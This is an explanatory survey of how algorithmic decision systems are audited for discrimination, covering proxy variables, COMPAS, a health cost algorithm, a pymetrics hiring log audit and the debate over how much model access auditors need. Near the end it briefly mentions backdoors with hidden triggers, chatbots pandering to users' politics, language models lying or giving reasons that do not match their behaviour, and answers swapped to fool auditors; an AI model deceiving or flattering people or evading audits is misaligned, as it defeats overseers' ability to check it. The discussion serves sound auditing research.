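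### Inputs that reveal the group only in combination

Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that their method removes all of an attribute's influence, because the auditor alters one input at a time. Suppose that half of group A rent in the city centre and half own homes in the suburbs, while half of group B own homes in the centre and half rent in the suburbs. Both groups have the same share of renters and the same share of city residents, so the auditor changes nothing. Yet the two inputs together identify everyone's group. If a model approved only central renters and suburban owners, it would accept all of group A and nobody from group B, but the auditor would find no influence.

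Some of the same researchers later tried to fix this in *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019). One neural network compresses each whole record into a code that should contain no information about the protected attribute, and another rebuilds the record from the code plus the attribute. The auditor can then change the attribute, have the second network rebuild the record with the proxies adjusted to match, and submit the result to the model. This method covers all the inputs at once and gives a result for each person as well as an average.

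On the Adult data, Marx and colleagues found much more influence from sex than a direct audit did. Their result depends on how well the networks perform, so they also report how accurately the networks rebuild the records and how much information about the attribute remains in the code. On images of simple shapes, where the model had to recognise hearts, their audit correctly ranked shape as the most influential attribute but found only a small influence, and the errors were high.

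### Training a copy of the model from its records

An auditor without query access can't submit altered records at all. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, work instead from logged inputs, scores and outcomes. They train a "mimic" model to reproduce the scores and a separate model, on the same records, to predict the actual outcomes. Both have a form that people can read:

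prediction = constant + effect of age + effect of race + effect of prior offences + …

The models can also add effects for pairs of inputs. Subtracting one model's effects from the other's shows where the scores assign more risk than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and sex as inputs. They argue that if a developer leaves race out, any bias spreads across all the inputs correlated with race and becomes harder to detect.

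They checked the approach on scores whose workings they knew. The mimic model recovered, from 126,457 New York police stops, the exact points that a simple weapon-risk formula gives each of its three inputs. For a Chicago police risk score, it picked out the eight inputs the police said they used and gave no weight to the eight they said they did not use, including race and sex.

For COMPAS, the mimic model rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified. But its predictions of the COMPAS score were typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale, and adding 3,000 records hardly helped. Tan and colleagues suspected that ProPublica's data lacked inputs that COMPAS uses. If so, and if those inputs help to predict reoffending, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The two models' errors had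 a small positive correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, compared with close to zero for the other three scores tested. The apparent effect of race may therefore partly reflect an input missing from the records.

Tan and colleagues also suggest that if the mimic model finds no effect of race, the original model has no racial bias, even through other inputs. The lender is a counterexample. Neighbourhood explains all of its decisions, so a mimic model given both race and neighbourhood would find no effect of race, despite the 40-point gap. Unless the auditor leaves out the proxy variables, finding no effect of race is evidence only about its direct influence.

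### Newer methods for finding proxy variables

US lenders mostly look for proxy variables before they build a model. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and outside specialists. Lenders typically use their judgement to review each input, check its correlation with protected attributes, and sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. One lawyer complained that regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on how to test.

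Correlation can miss an input that reveals the group only at certain values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes checking the most revealing value or range of values instead. The lender chooses a number B, which is how many times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it before the lender treats the input as a proxy variable. If the group makes up a share p of all applicants, its share among people with that value must reach

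threshold = B × p / (1 − p + B × p)

With B at 19 and a group that makes up 20% of applicants, the threshold is 83%. In one simulation, the group made up 91% of one of ten bands of values, although the ordinary correlation was only 0.02. Sharma also adjusts flagged inputs instead of deleting them. In California census data, dropping education cut a model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887, while versions adjusted by a neural network kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the work and has patents pending on it.

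This test would pass the lender in the example. The high-income neighbourhood produces a 40-point gap, but it is only 2.3 times as common in group A as in group B, below even the lenient value of 3 that Sharma uses for the census data. Sharma designed the test to catch disparate treatment and accepts that lenders must check for disparate impact separately. The test also examines inputs one at a time.

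Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, do consider combinations of facts. They look for the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision, then check whether all the real people who fit those facts belong to one group. In their German Credit example, no single woman was borrowing to buy a car, so a decision that rests on being single and wanting a car loan applies only to men. They also prove that where such a pattern exists, a model that uses sex and one that doesn't can treat every real person identically. Swapping sex would expose only the model that uses it. However, their definition requires everyone who fits the facts to belong to one group, and the lender's neighbourhoods would not meet that requirement. A combination may also be missing from a dataset of 1,000 people by chance.

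All of these checks can show that the data contain information about a group without showing that the model uses it. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted sex from Taiwanese credit records with an AUC of up to 0.65. They concluded that models trained on those records were biased, although the models had passed three standard fairness measures. But sex would be just as predictable from these records if the bank approved everyone.

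Cornacchia and colleagues probe the model directly. They alter a rejected person's inputs until the model approves the application, and then use a separate classifier to predict whether the new profile is male or female. With the six remaining Adult inputs and the most accurate income model, the predicted sex switched 59 to 69 percentage points more often for women's profiles than for men's. We should expect some of this gap from any accurate model, because men in these data earn more, so a profile altered to look better paid will tend to look more male.

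Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, start from the prices themselves. They estimate how strongly a rating factor predicts the price, then add the protected attribute to the calculation and see how far the estimate shifts. A large shift suggests that the factor was standing in for the attribute. The usual test treats the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same prices:

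variance of the shift = variance of estimate 1 + variance of estimate 2 − 2 × their covariance

Leaving out the covariance makes the shift look much less certain than it is. The usual formula flagged none of 34 car insurers in Illinois. With the corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant at all 34, and at 16 it also exceeded the threshold Huang and Hooker had set for practical importance. They present this as an illustration rather than a verdict on any insurer, because their data are quotes by zip code and include no individual customers.

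## The case for logs: measure how real people were treated

Huang and Hooker's insurance quotes show the price in each zip code but not how many people paid it, whereas a log audit starts from the records of those who did.

How much a model disadvantages a group depends on who applies as well as on the model. Suppose an auditor invents 100 applicants from each group, spreads both groups evenly across the town, and submits their applications to the lender in the two-neighbourhood example. The lender approves half of each group, so the test shows no gap, even though approval rates among its real applicants differ by 40 points.

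A log audit can also detect a disparity without identifying the proxy variables that cause it. Gradient feature auditing misses the model that approves only city-centre renters and suburban homeowners, but counting its approvals by group would show that they all went to group A.

If the records include final decisions, they also reflect what happened around the model, such as the threshold in force that month, missing data and staff overruling the score. An audit that only probes the model leaves these out.

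Finally, log audits fit US employment guidance, which measures disparate impact by comparing selection rates among the people who applied for a particular job. In a white paper, the hiring-software vendor pymetrics (2023) also promised frequent checks on real applicants after launch because "the applicant pool can highly impact hiring flow".

### From selection rates to a significance test

The basic procedure is short:

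1. Choose one decision process, such as hiring for one job, and collect every application to it.
2. Calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio.
3. Test whether the difference could be chance.

For the last step, auditors often use a two-proportion z-test. It asks how large the gap is compared with the gaps that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

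p = favourable decisions in both groups / applicants in both groups

z = (rate of A − rate of B) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/number in A + 1/number in B)]

If the underlying rates were equal, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty. At the lender, p is 0.5 and there are 100 applicants in each group, so z is 0.40 / 0.071, or about 5.7. With only ten applicants in each group, seven approvals against three would give the same impact ratio of 0.43, but z would be about 1.8, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

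Auditors usually flag a disparity only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the z-test is statistically significant. If they used the ratio alone, they would flag many chance differences in small samples, and if they used the z-test alone, they would flag trivial differences in very large ones.

If the records include outcomes, the auditor can also compare error rates and calibration between groups. The best-known audit of this kind started a dispute over which of the two an unbiased score should equalise.

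### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

The company Northpointe sold COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

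ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. It treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The analysis therefore used scores in place of judges' decisions. The main comparison included 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
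|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of the whole group who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

Among people who did not reoffend, 55% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants got a low score. ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants with similar criminal histories, ages, charges and later behaviour. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

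Northpointe replied that the right comparison was predictive value. In both groups, about six in ten defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, so a judge could draw nearly the same conclusion from such a score whatever the defendant's race. The criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues made a similar argument about calibration, and found that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

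Both sides had described the records correctly. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both findings could hold at once. For any yes-or-no prediction, with base rate p and predictive value PPV,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose COMPAS had the same predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both groups, which are roughly its figures for all defendants. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 42% for a group with a base rate of 51%, and 26% for a group with a base rate of 39%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced most of the gap that ProPublica found.

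Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who go on to reoffend get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Approximate fairness does not avoid the problem, because a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data nearly fit one of those two exceptions. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

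Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that Northpointe built COMPAS badly. They do measure who bears the cost of its mistakes. In a simple case where a high-risk label always brings a longer penalty, Chouldechova shows that the average extra penalty for non-reoffenders in the worse-off group is

extra penalty = (long penalty − short penalty) × difference in false positive rates

If the label added 30 days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend on average 6.4 days longer in jail than white defendants. Calibration does not reduce this difference. Chouldechova also found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had few previous offences, so it did not come only from defendants with long records.

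ProPublica's dataset was also flawed because it dropped people without a new arrest if they had less than two years of follow-up, but did not apply the same cut-off to reoffenders. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The main finding still holds because a false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, so the extra reoffenders barely affect it. Predictive values use both groups, so the error makes the 63% and 59% in the table too high.

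Both sides of the dispute also assumed that a new arrest is a good measure of reoffending. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who, discussing a different risk score, suggested that bias in the justice system might distort reoffending figures. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated for arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

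### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that choosing the wrong outcome can hide a large disparity. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

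Spending reflects illness less well for people with worse access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and a health system will spend $10,000 on one and $7,000 on the other. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, and the second will have to become sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

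An auditor who compared the scores only with later costs might have found nothing wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They warn that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it starts from the objective an institution has already chosen. The records exposed the problem only because they also included patients' health, which the researchers could compare with the scores.

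Probing this model by altering patients' inputs could show an auditor what raises the score, but not how sick the patients with a given score are. Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer checked the log audit's finding against its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

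### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger log audit, of the hiring vendor pymetrics. The company gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement gave the company no veto over the findings.

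Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees in the role from random players in pymetrics' database. The model scores each applicant, and a score above 0.5 produces a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications do not score high enough. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics says that it removes bias from every model before using it.

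The vendor passes when all applications are pooled. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of white applicants', an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this calculation misapplies the guidelines, which were meant for an employer filling a particular job. They therefore repeated it for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

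Running hundreds of tests produces some false alarms, so the analysis also used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

| Applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
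| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. On average, no more than about four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants should be false alarms. The uncorrected count may matter too, since a regulator can investigate one suspicious employer without testing the other 771 positions. Differences by sex were much smaller. Seventeen positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. Bommasani and colleagues also compared groups by race and sex together, and found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

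Of the applications Black applicants submitted, 26% went to positions where the system discriminated against their group, while 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The second figure is higher because some people applied for several jobs and are counted if any one of them was such a position. Some coverage has confused the two measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by members of the research team, gives 26% as the share of applicants.

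If the models had recommended Black applicants at these positions as often as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Fewer than a quarter of the positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so an investigator could start with those.

### Why the pooled figure looks acceptable

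Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Averaged together, the two patterns cancel out. But a pooled figure can look acceptable even if no job favours the disadvantaged group, as in this invented case of a vendor with two clients:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
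| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 150 of 300 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 220 of 400 (55%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.92 |

The warehouse model treats the groups equally, but the finance model recommends group B far less often than group A, with a z of about 3.5. Group B still has the higher recommendation rate when the figures are pooled, because most of its members applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends most applicants. That higher pooled rate does not help the applicants rejected for the finance job.

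Something like this probably happened at pymetrics. The 11,513 missing recommendations amount to 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants, which is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points. Other positions therefore seem to have offset part of the shortfall. Only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so outright reversals can't explain much of the offset. Differences in where people applied and small advantages at many positions are more likely explanations.

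Grouping positions by occupation hides nearly as much. Among management jobs, for example, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.87, but five of the 34 positions tested show adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering is the only occupational group with ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The choice also affects compliance with audit laws. New York City's Local Law 144 lets a vendor give an auditor records from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge them all. A vendor that followed the example could publish a ratio of 0.90 without ever reporting the 82 positions.

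Pooling can also suggest unequal treatment where there is none. If group B had applied mostly for the finance job and both models had treated the groups equally, group B would still have done worse in the pooled figures. Per-position analysis avoids both errors, but its samples are smaller. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to be tested for Black applicants.

### How the vendor's own evidence came out differently

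Before this study, researchers at pymetrics had published their own log audit, which covered about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs at 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 between Black and white candidates, and concluded that building a model to reduce disparate impact works.

Strictly speaking, they averaged the ratios of separate models, giving more weight to those with more minority candidates, instead of pooling all the applications. The effect is similar, because one reassuring number still summarises dozens of jobs. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve around 0.93, roughly one job in ten would fall below 0.8. That is close to what Bommasani and colleagues later found, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

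*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an outside audit of pymetrics by computer scientists at Northeastern University, which the company paid for in 2020. To protect the auditors' independence, pymetrics paid the university through a grant, in full, before it received the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

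Wilson and colleagues read the source code and eight of the notebooks that pymetrics' data scientists use to build models. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed client projects, one of which was supplied with its data. They found that the code tested each model correctly against the four-fifths rule and did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated employee data, and failed. The code would not have stopped a data scientist from skipping the test, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer made that difficult. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

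All of this concerned tests before launch. Pymetrics ran them on a pool of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their race and sex and were selected so that each group was equally represented. The people who later apply for a particular job in finance may be quite different. Wilson and colleagues warned that an unrepresentative pool could make the bias tests unreliable. They regarded the company's checks on real applicants as a reasonable safeguard, but the contract excluded those checks from the audit.

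A model can therefore pass on the test pool and fail on its real applicants without any error in the code or in either study. This is the most likely reason for the different results, but it is unproven because Bommasani and colleagues did not run the same models on both sets of people. The records are better evidence of whether applicants were treated equally, because the earlier audit established that the company did what it said it did before launch, while applicants are affected by what the model does after launch.

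The records also have gaps. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues did not infer the race of the others, partly because they had no names. They had the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' decisions, so they used the recommendations as a proxy. They treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, which is reasonable for positions that attract an average of 2,404 applications. That assumption may be less safe when there are fewer applicants, since earlier research found that employers then shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants whom software had ranked in the bottom half.

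The researchers also could not tell from the records why the gaps arose. Something in how people play the games must differ between groups at these positions, but the study does not identify which games or traits are responsible. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Under US law, adverse impact can start an investigation, and an employer can answer it by showing that the test predicts performance. The researchers could not say whether pymetrics's clients would be able to show this, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served those clients equally well.

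### Rejected everywhere, and the use of replay

Because so many employers used one vendor, the same records can be used to measure how often a person is rejected everywhere they applied, which can't be measured from a single employer's files. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Among the 522 people who applied to ten, it was 4%, or about 20 people.

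Some people will be unlucky every time even if employers decide independently. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that each person applied to:

chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ is the selection rate at the first position and k is the number of positions. If four positions each rejected 42% of applicants, about the average in these data, and the decisions were independent, 3% of people would be rejected from all four. Using the actual rates, the researchers found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independence predicts, however many applications they made. In a few cases this was because the same model served positions at more than one company, as 42 models did. More often, different models scored the same stored results from games that applicants can play only once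 every 330 days.

The independence formula fitted well for a comparison set, the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US firms. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those résumés were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers with nothing in common would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The records show that rejections cluster, but they can't separate the effect of sharing a vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

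The researchers wanted to know whether people rejected everywhere would have done better with other jobs. The models always give the same score for the same game results, so pymetrics could run old results through models that had never scored that applicant. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked the company to score them on 495 models. Because the company's systems had changed over the years, only 939 of the applicants had usable results.

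All 939 people got a recommendation from at least one model, and the least successful person got 52. Nobody applies for every job, so for a more realistic test, the researchers gave each person a wider set of options, made up of the models they had faced and any model that shared applicants with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. The researchers then drew applications at random from each person's set. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

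This replay changed the job and kept the person the same. Running one fixed group of people through every model could also help explain the racial gaps. If a model still recommended far fewer Black than white applicants, the cause would be the model. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be who had applied for that job. The existing sample is too small for this, because only 3.6% of applicants in the full data said they were Black, so a random 939 would include about 34 of them. An auditor would need to select people by race to get enough Black applicants.

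## The case for more access than either approach gives

The pymetrics records showed racial gaps at dozens of positions but not which games or traits produced them. Casper and colleagues expect problems like this whenever auditors see only inputs and outputs. They say these "black-box" audits generalise poorly, cannot examine a system's components separately, can give misleading results, explain decisions unreliably, and offer little help with repairs. They argue that a rigorous audit also needs access to the model's internals and the code, documentation and data behind it.

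Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithmic auditing company ORCAA, answered all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She denies that her audits generalise poorly. She says most of the other criticisms are true but not an auditor's problem.

Casper and colleagues use "black box" to mean query access, where the auditor designs the inputs, while O'Neil uses it for any audit done without looking inside the model. Her own audits use historical data from companies or regulators, so they are log audits. She is therefore defending log audits against criticisms aimed mostly at probing, and several of her replies hold only if the logs are complete.

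### Average gaps and rare failures

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They may miss failures such as backdoors, hidden triggers that change how the model behaves. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule such failures out. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get, and so sees "how actual people were actually treated".

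Whether that is enough depends on what the auditor is checking. Cen and Alur write legal requirements as a quantity g that must not exceed zero. Two of their examples, in words, are:

equal selection rates: g = size of the selection-rate gap − largest gap allowed

no serious failure: g = greatest harm from any input − greatest harm allowed

A good sample of applicants can answer a question about an average, because one unusual applicant hardly changes it, but can't establish the worst harm a model could do, because that may come from an input nobody has tried. The usual measures of group discrimination are averages, so O'Neil's reply succeeds for them if the records cover everyone who applied. If a hiring tool discards incomplete applications without logging them, and one group submits more of those, the measured gap between groups will be wrong. Even complete records describe only the model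 that produced them, and the company may since have replaced it.

Untested inputs are also much less of a problem for a simple model. The lender's model has at most two inputs, race and neighbourhood, with two values each, so four queries reveal everything it does. If a credit model adds points in proportion to each of 20 numerical inputs, 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores reveal the whole formula. An earlier version of Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* suggests capping the number of queries, because an auditor with enough of them could reconstruct any model. Nobody could query a language model that thoroughly, because it accepts any text. A hiring tool built on one has the same problem, since it might react to any phrase in a résumé.

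### Whether something is wrong, and where

An auditor with only query access cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. O'Neil agrees, but says that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave finding the cause and fixing it to others. She adds that doing both audits and repairs would create a conflict of interest. An auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a reason to find some, or to find only the fixable ones.

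This division of labour is sensible for a regulator deciding whether to open an investigation. It works less well once someone must be held responsible for the disparity. Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and recruiters then interview half of those who passed in each group. The final figures are 30 and 20, an impact ratio of 0.67. From these figures alone, the auditor can't tell whether the tool or the recruiters caused the disparity. With records of both stages, the auditor could see that the ratio was already 0.67 after the tool's screening, without opening the model. If a claimant must prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, as the Office of Legal Counsel now holds, finding out where the disparity arose is part of establishing that something is wrong.

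O'Neil's answer on repairs also doesn't address whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, which matters in discrimination cases. The pymetrics researchers could not answer that question. Answering it requires training alternative models and comparing them, which takes suitable training data and a measure of how well people did the job. For credit and hiring models, this is one of the best arguments for access to more than inputs and outputs.

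### Passing a test and explaining a decision

Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. O'Neil says an auditor shouldn't care about the reasoning if the system passes consistently, and recommends several tests instead of one.

The choice of tests then matters a great deal. The decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested approved men and women at nearly equal rates, yet some of its decisions changed when only the applicant's sex did. To catch this, the battery of tests would need either to swap the applicant's sex, which requires query access, or to compare men and women with otherwise similar applications. That comparison works only if the records include every input the model used.

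O'Neil's example is the health algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. A battery of tests that didn't measure patients' health might have passed it. Documentation can help, because an auditor who reads that a model predicts cost will know to ask whether cost is a fair measure of need. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that knowing how developers built and tested a system helps auditors choose their own tests.

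O'Neil's opponents say that methods which alter inputs and watch the outputs often fail to identify what caused a decision. She goes further, saying that explanations of algorithms "are almost always nonsense" and that auditors should test for harm instead. Calling them nonsense is too sweeping for a credit model. If an auditor changes only the address and the score falls by 60 points, the address caused the fall. Dividing one decision among several inputs is harder, and seeing inside the model does not always settle the question. The two versions of the Shapley value disagreed about whether race contributed to an approval at the lender, even though the lender's rule was fully known.

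Testing for harm to groups also does not show why a particular applicant was rejected. Casper and colleagues note that people in some jurisdictions, including the European Union, may have a right to an explanation. Their argument for more access is stronger for language models, whose stated reasons often do not match what drove the answer, as Karvonen and Marks found when models screened job applicants.

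### What the internals, code and training data would add

With a neural network's weights, an auditor can calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each input, and use this to search for cases where the model fails. This is far more efficient than trial and error when the model has thousands of inputs. It helps less with a credit model that has 20 inputs, and hardly at all with a decision tree, because most small changes to a tree's inputs don't change its output and the rest change it abruptly.

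Auditors can also examine what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. A lender's decisions are easier to check, because an auditor can count approvals in each group. With full access, auditors can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to see whether harmful abilities resurface. This matters for a chatbot that might be able to explain how to commit a crime, but hardly matters for a model that only produces a credit score.

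Training data and documentation are more useful for decision systems. Casper and colleagues note that a developer's use of an unrepresentative group of people can point to biases in the resulting model. At pymetrics, knowing which current employees each model was trained on might have helped explain the gaps at particular positions.

Wilson and colleagues read pymetrics' source code but did not see the gaps that later appeared in records of real applicants. For a hiring model, complete logs may be more useful than the source code. Casper and colleagues accept that more access is "necessary but not sufficient", and that auditors can still fail through conflicts of interest, narrow scope or lack of money.

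### Query access as the minimum

Cen and Alur take a middle position. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure and the finished model. Developers can use the same data or procedure to produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so inspecting the data or procedure gives only suggestive evidence. Queries to the finished model give evidence about the system people will face. The earlier version of their paper compares querying the model to crash-testing a car, whereas full access would also let the auditor inspect every part of the car.

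One proposal treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have and would determine any further access by framing the audit as a statistical test. The auditor states the requirement, chooses what to presume and how much error to tolerate, then works out what evidence the test needs. The presumption also affects how much a company will disclose. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool complies with the law, the employer benefits from disclosing as little as possible, because weak evidence will not overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes that the tool breaks the law, the employer has a reason to disclose more.

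Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144. The law concerns selection rates, so they see no clear need for more than query access if the auditor has a realistic set of applicants. An auditor would need more access to judge what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or how to fix a problem. On these points Cen and Alur largely agree with Casper and colleagues.

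But calling query access the minimum seems too strong. ProPublica, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the researchers who studied the health algorithm all reported important disparities without it. Cen and Alur blur the issue by also counting observing a hiring algorithm's ratings of job applicants as black-box access, which would let some logs meet their minimum. Their argument is convincing for an auditor who wants to attribute a gap to the model, but records can be enough to show that a gap exists.

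### The debate in 2025 and 2026

More recent work looks more closely at what access auditors can realistically get. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more secretive, which increases demand for methods that don't require them to open their models. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, reply to Casper and colleagues that auditors are usually restricted to black-box access rather than choosing it. An auditor who knows more about a model needs fewer queries but depends more on what the company discloses. If a lender falsely describes its model as a small decision tree, an auditor who plans queries around that description may reach the wrong conclusion. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore advise auditors to assume as little as possible, and want outside enforcement to verify any assumptions auditors do make.

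O'Neil's reliance on historical data has also been challenged. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that trimming or anonymising individual records could make comparisons between groups much less accurate. They also blame limited access for much of the dispute over COMPAS, but this is doubtful because ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of two conflicting measures mattered, and better data would not have settled that.

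For general-purpose AI, there are now detailed proposals for deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The lowest takes a few weeks or months and relies mainly on queries to several versions of a model. The third involves full access over several years, and the highest is meant to detect deliberate deception. Casper is one of the paper's many co-authors. Its principle that access should be proportional to the assurance sought is close to Cen and Alur's view. Some questions do require a model's weights, such as Diakopoulos's example of whether further training would undo a chatbot's safeguards, but that question doesn't arise for a credit model, which has no such safeguards.

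The most direct test of the disagreement is *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026). The researchers trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups in the average predictions of small models with five inputs. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 generally cut the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the models' scores and internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. A larger auditing network also helped, but partly because of the method used, since an auditor who simply subtracts one average from the other needs hardly any computing power.

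The results were quite different when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, however many queries they made. Seeing the scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers added about another 0.11. In a third task, detecting lies by language models, seeing one internal layer added 0.13 and seeing more layers added almost nothing. Even with full access, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on.

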